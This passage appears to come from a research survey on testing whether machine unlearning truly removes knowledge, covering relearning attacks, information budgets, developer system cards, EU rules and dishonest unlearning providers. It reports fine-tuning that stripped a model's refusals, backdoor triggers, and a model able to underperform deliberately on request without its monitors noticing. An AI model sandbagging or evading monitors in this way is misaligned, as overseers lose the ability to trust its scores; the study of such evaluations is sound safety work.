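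When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays in the ordinary way, two of the methods resisted the attack much better, keeping recovery below 35% of the original model's accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase are easier to remove than facts from the original training. This is a problem for testers because invented facts like TOFU's are the cleanest controls but may make an unlearning method look better than it is.

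Retraining small image classifiers takes little compute, so Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, could run the same attack on a true retrained control. They made classifiers forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the retrained control stayed at 50%. By their standard, unlearning succeeds if the attack leaves the unlearned model no more accurate on the forget set than the control. Typical pictures made a poor test because unlearned models and the control behaved alike on them.

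A control can gain a lot when the attack uses real examples of what the model should have forgotten. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports that its control, a classifier retrained without one class of picture, went from 0% to 66% on that class after an attack with labelled examples. The paper's own attack, which uses no pictures, raised the control to only 12%. It feeds random vectors into the classifier's last layer, labels the ones the model is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains that layer. Models produced by some unlearning methods still recovered more than the control under this attack.

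If the control scores almost as high as the original model, the test can't distinguish them. In Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues' *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), refitting the last layer gave a score of 0.953 for retrained models and 0.975 for the original, which leaves a gap of about two points for detecting any remaining knowledge. A backdoor gives a much clearer contrast, because a clean model hasn't been trained to respond to the trigger. After an edit to the last layer had made a backdoor look weak, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought it back, while a clean model stayed near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also train several controls with different random seeds to see how much the controls vary.

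An unlearned model can also gain less from the attack than its control does, as happened in *UNO* (2025) with image generators that had unlearned one kind of handwritten digit. Such a result may reflect active resistance rather than cleaner removal, as with the TOFU models that scored below the retrained control in repeated sampling.

### Unrelated text and relearning speed

Few developers can afford to retrain a large language model as a control. One substitute is to fine-tune the unlearned model on text that couldn't teach it the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that harmless data should not restore the target knowledge in a retrained model but often does in an unlearned one. O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left their filtered models' scores unchanged. The text should differ from the test in format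 as well as subject, because Phi-1.5 improved after training on questions about other people.

Testers also measure how quickly an ability returns. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and that a hidden ability can return after a few gradient steps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses relearning speed to score unlearning, counting slower relearning as better.

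Relearning speed can be compared with the speed of a model learning the material for the first time. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for judging whether 50 steps is fast or slow, but this comparison can provide one. If a new learner needs 2,000 steps on the same data to reach a score that the unlearned model reaches in 20, the unlearned model almost certainly had a head start. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a safeguard such as TAR can disrupt the first steps of training without removing anything.

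Different starting points also distort the comparison, since a model that begins at 40% accuracy has less to regain than one that begins at 25%. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved models throughout unlearning and attacked pairs with nearly the same accuracy. Their method, MCU, still reduced relearning in these comparisons.

### Fixing an information budget

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could inject, and limit it. For prompts, they suggest the adversarial compression ratio, which Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*:

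ratio = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly

A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. The search for a short prompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the model produces the text, the search repeats with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more steps.

Famous quotations had high compression ratios, meaning they were much longer than the prompts that produced them, whereas texts published after a model's training did not compress. The later texts are an important control because a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself prove that the model knew the text. A freely chosen token can hold 15 bits, so if each token of predictable English needs only four, a 10-token prompt could encode 37 tokens of text. Models that had unlearned a text could still compress it nearly as well as before.

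The answer format matters here too. For written answers on WMDP-Bio, Feng and colleagues found that the median ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.25 after RMU and to 1.58 after NPO. When the model only had to choose a letter, neither method much changed how often the search succeeded. This is unsurprising, because the search had five free tokens, or 75 bits, to convey a two-bit answer.

For fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

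EDL = Σ (loss on each example just before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose a model trains on 100 four-choice questions and its loss falls from 2 bits per question to 0.2. If the model already had the ability, the loss might drop after five examples, which gives an EDL of 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If the model had to learn the ability, with the loss falling steadily throughout training, the EDL would be about 90 bits. With random labels, the EDL is zero on average, because nothing the model learns helps with new examples. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level.

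A tester can also limit how many parameters the attack may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters produced up to half the improvement that full fine-tuning did.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that the limit must be neither too tight nor too loose. They studied a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, using a small set of added weights. With 5% of those weights, it reached 64% of its fully fine-tuned score for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. The difference disappeared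 when they used all the added weights, and the model learned nothing when they used too few.

Safety training may have made Qwen resist anger and drug recommendations, which would exaggerate the contrast. But a Gemma model with a known tendency to express distress showed a similar pattern when tested with harmless behaviours as controls. It learned to express distress with 5% of the added weights, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds. These experiments looked for hidden behaviours, and a budget that works for them might be too large or too small for forgotten facts. A tester could try several budgets on a control model that never had the knowledge and choose one at which it still scores no better than guessing.

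## What developers and regulators accept as proof of removal

Developers who release a model usually report that a dangerous capability is below some threshold, which is a weaker claim than removal. Their tests therefore have to measure how much the model can do.

### The gpt-oss fine-tuning tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller language model. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, cut several biology datasets by about half, and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

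They used reinforcement learning to reward one version of the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they also used reinforcement learning to train the model with a web browser on a mixture of public and private questions, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they trained it on real protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had planted errors.

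Wallace and colleagues searched over weights as a strong attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with $1 million to $10 million of computing time that could not train such a model from scratch. They do not state in the main text how much computation their own runs used.

One test asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. A tester who tested only the released model would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

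Wallace and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either biology or hacking.

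These tests are better suited to showing that a model stays below a capability threshold than to showing that a capability has been removed. The fine-tuned model had a browser and extra biology training, so a high score would not have shown that the knowledge was in the original weights. The source of the knowledge doesn't matter when the question is how dangerous the model could become.

The tests also give little reason to trust the changes to the training data. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, yet after Wallace and colleagues trained that model to stop refusing, it did about as well in biology as gpt-oss. Halving some of the data therefore seems to have had little effect, although the two models may differ in other ways. The comparison is weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous documents, and Wallace and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could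 gain more by training the model on the documents the filter had removed.

Fine-tuning on 264 practice challenges barely improved the model's hacking. The model had not been refusing these tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from repeated attempts to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

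METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days (METR, 2025). OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table shows eight as adopted, perhaps because METR considers one only partly addressed.

When asked for clear criteria for the High threshold, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not the rule OpenAI used to reach a decision from them. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

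### System cards from September 2026

Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 multiple-choice questions (63.3%) about practical knowledge for making biological threats. The card then counts refusals and partial refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%.

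SecureBio, which also tested Astra, instead leaves out questions the model refuses. On the same 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction is better than treating a refusal as ignorance, but neither would catch a model that deliberately answers incorrectly. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could do this without its monitors detecting it.

Three of Astra's four scores for laboratory troubleshooting exceeded OpenAI's thresholds after this correction, so the company treats the model as High in biology. For the next level, "Critical", OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design. It ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse, on at least three of them. No score reached a threshold. The helpful-only version did better than the ordinary one on two tests and worse on another, so a tester should run both and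 keep the higher score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a similar approach. Expert red-teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because the finished model tended to refuse. That snapshot also sometimes refused or underperformed on hazardous biology, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

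The red-teamers rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. If only the third had taken part, the model would have looked useless. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

Some of the tests in these documents, with the budgets their developers gave, were:

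| Model and test | Kind of test | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology and hacking | Weight changes | Assumed attacker with $1–10 million of computing time |
| gpt-oss-120b, hacking | Repeated sampling | Extrapolated to 367 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, laboratory troubleshooting | Fixed questions | Up to 322 questions per test |
| GPT-6 Astra, harmful requests | Search by attackers that adapt over several turns | Results given by number of attempts |
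| GPT-6 Astra, attack on a web browser | Autonomous search by the model | 41 hours, with up to 64 subagents |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, weapons scenarios | Search by human experts | Not stated |

The browser test shows how much the time limit can matter. A tester who had stopped after a day would have reported that Astra had failed, because it first produced a working attack after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

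Neither developer lists a fine-tuning attack among its biology tests for these models. Both keep the weights private, which makes such tests less urgent. But Che and colleagues found that tampering with weights also helps predict what untried prompts might reveal.

The two companies disclose even less about filtered data. In their sections on training data, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information, and Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying data. Neither company says there whether it removed hazardous biology material, how much it removed or what difference that made. An outsider can't use these descriptions as evidence that the models never learned the material.

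### What European rules ask for

Data-protection law comes closest to a legal test of removal. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract a person's data from the model or that a query would produce such data, even by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

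This amounts to a worst-case standard with a limit on the attacker. The Board gives no numerical threshold, but it lists attacks that a developer's tests might cover, such as reconstructing training data or working out whether a particular record was in it. It also expects a publicly available model to need more testing than one only a company's employees can use. Passing a test of random questions would not be enough, because it reveals little about whether someone searching for one person's data could find it.

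The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers dangerous capabilities. Developers can choose to sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, which may include fine-tuning, better tools and more computation. The methods must at least match those the relevant misusers could use, and must reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the code.

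The code mainly sets a standard for how hard to test, and lets developers define how much risk is acceptable. Neither the code nor the Board's opinion requires a model to match one retrained without the data. A developer could meet both and still be unable to show that a capability has been removed rather than suppressed.

### When the provider is dishonest

Most of these tests assume that the developer wants to know the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied a provider that promises to delete someone's data and retrain, but tries to keep the benefit of the data. The person who asked for the deletion has two ways to check:

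- Before training, they plant a backdoor in their own data. After the deletion, they test whether the trigger still works.
- They ask the provider for a record of the retraining and rerun its steps. The record must show the weights and the batch of data at every step.

If wₜ is the weights after step t, dₜ the batch of data and g the training rule, a valid record has to satisfy two conditions at every step:

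‖wₜ − g(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ ε, and dₜ contains none of the deleted data

The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences between computers.

The first way to cheat is to retrain the model with carefully chosen batches. Whenever a batch would have contained a deleted image, the provider substitutes the most similar remaining image with the same label. Or it samples several permitted batches and picks the one whose effect on the weights would be closest to the original batch's. The record is genuine, so it passes even with ε = 0. The backdoor disappears because the substitutes don't contain the trigger.

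The second way is to forge the record by making small edits to the original training record. This takes much less time but leaves the backdoor working, and the forged record passes only if the checker allows some error.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on small image classifiers. The scores below measure how well each model classified the deleted images, out of 100:

| Model | Chance of passing the backdoor check, CIFAR-10 | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, handwritten digits |
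|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | Almost zero | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Honestly retrained | 99.8% | 83.6 | 96.4 |
| Retrained with chosen batches | 99.7% | 82.4 to 83.8 | 96.3 to 98.2 |
| Forged record | Almost zero | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The method that passed both checks kept little that these scores can measure. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than honest retraining. On handwritten digits, the better of its two versions kept just over half of the original model's advantage, which was only three points. The forged record kept nearly everything but failed the backdoor check. These results clearly show that a provider can pass both checks without retraining honestly, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so while keeping much of what it promised to delete.

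A checker could make the first kind of cheating harder by fixing the random order of the batches in advance. But few providers can afford to retrain a large language model for each deletion, so an outsider usually has to rely on tests of the finished model, and a dishonest provider can train the model to pass those tests.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No, who want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, blame some of the confusion about evidence on the word itself. One common version of their definition compares the unlearned model X with a retrained model Y. For every set S of possible outcomes:

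P(X in S) ≤ e^ε · P(Y in S) + δ, and the same with X and Y swapped

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if 1% of retraining runs would produce a model that knows a certain fact, at most about 1.1% of unlearning runs may produce one.

Yoon and colleagues would rename most of the methods in this literature, classifying NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal. They argue that the shared name, "unlearning", encourages researchers to promise deletion and then measure only whether the model stops giving certain answers.

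In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model might refuse every question in that dataset but keep the general skill it gained from the data. By their definition, unlearning has failed in that case unless a model retrained without the data would have the same skill.

Yoon and colleagues also discuss several objections. Many users only need a model not to reveal something, retraining a frontier model for comparison is often unaffordable, and a retrained model may still know the deleted facts from other data. The researchers reply that these are reasons to state a different goal or a substitute for the retrained model, and that neither changes what deletion means.

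The objection about repeated facts is especially important for dangerous knowledge. A developer could delete a set of biology papers, exactly match a model retrained without them, and still have a model that learned the same methods from other papers. The deletion would meet the narrow definition without making the model safer, so that definition is a poor standard for removing a capability, though it is a good one for deleting data.

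The reasons for keeping the broader use of "unlearning" are mostly practical. The word is already common, and qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" could separate the goals. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a specific guarantee and a model to compare against. The two sides then seem to disagree about little except the name.

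### One claim, reworded for three cases

Suppose a developer wants to announce, "We have removed hazardous biology from our model." Whether the evidence supports this claim depends on who will use the model and how. The figures in these examples are invented.

For a hosted model in ordinary use, the developer might check one answer from each of 10,000 randomly chosen biology conversations and find no leaks. This puts the 95% upper limit on detected leaks at 0.03%, or 0.06% for all leaks if the grader catches only half of them. The developer could write:

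> "We found no hazardous information in 10,000 answers from randomly chosen biology conversations. If our grader catches at least half of the answers that contain hazardous information, we are 95% confident that such answers make up no more than 0.06% of answers in similar conversations."

The word "removed" has to go, because a refusal or an output filter could produce the same result.

If the hosted model will face hostile users, that percentage no longer helps, since they won't choose their questions at random. The developer needs to describe the attackers and compare the results with a model that never learned the material:

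> "Fifty red-teamers who knew our unlearning method, and an automated attacker with 5,000 attempts per question, tried to recover the answers to 200 questions. They recovered no more than they did from a control model that had never learned the material. We did not test stronger attackers."

Without a control, the developer could report only how many answers the attackers recovered. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer also needs to test whether changing the weights restores the capability.

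For released weights, the claim has to cover changes to the model as well as prompts:

> "We attacked the model with prompts, activation edits, quantization and fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biology text, and ran each attack five times. On 1,000 questions, its best score was within four points of a control model's best score under the same attacks. More training, or a prompt containing the answers, could still give it this capability."

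The four points matter because, with 1,000 questions, chance alone could produce or hide a difference of about that size.

The developer must also decide whose budget to assume. METR notes that its review of gpt-oss did not cover the case where a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrains the model and publishes the new weights. An attacker with little money could then start from those weights, so the limit on fine-tuning in the original claim would no longer describe what that attacker could do.
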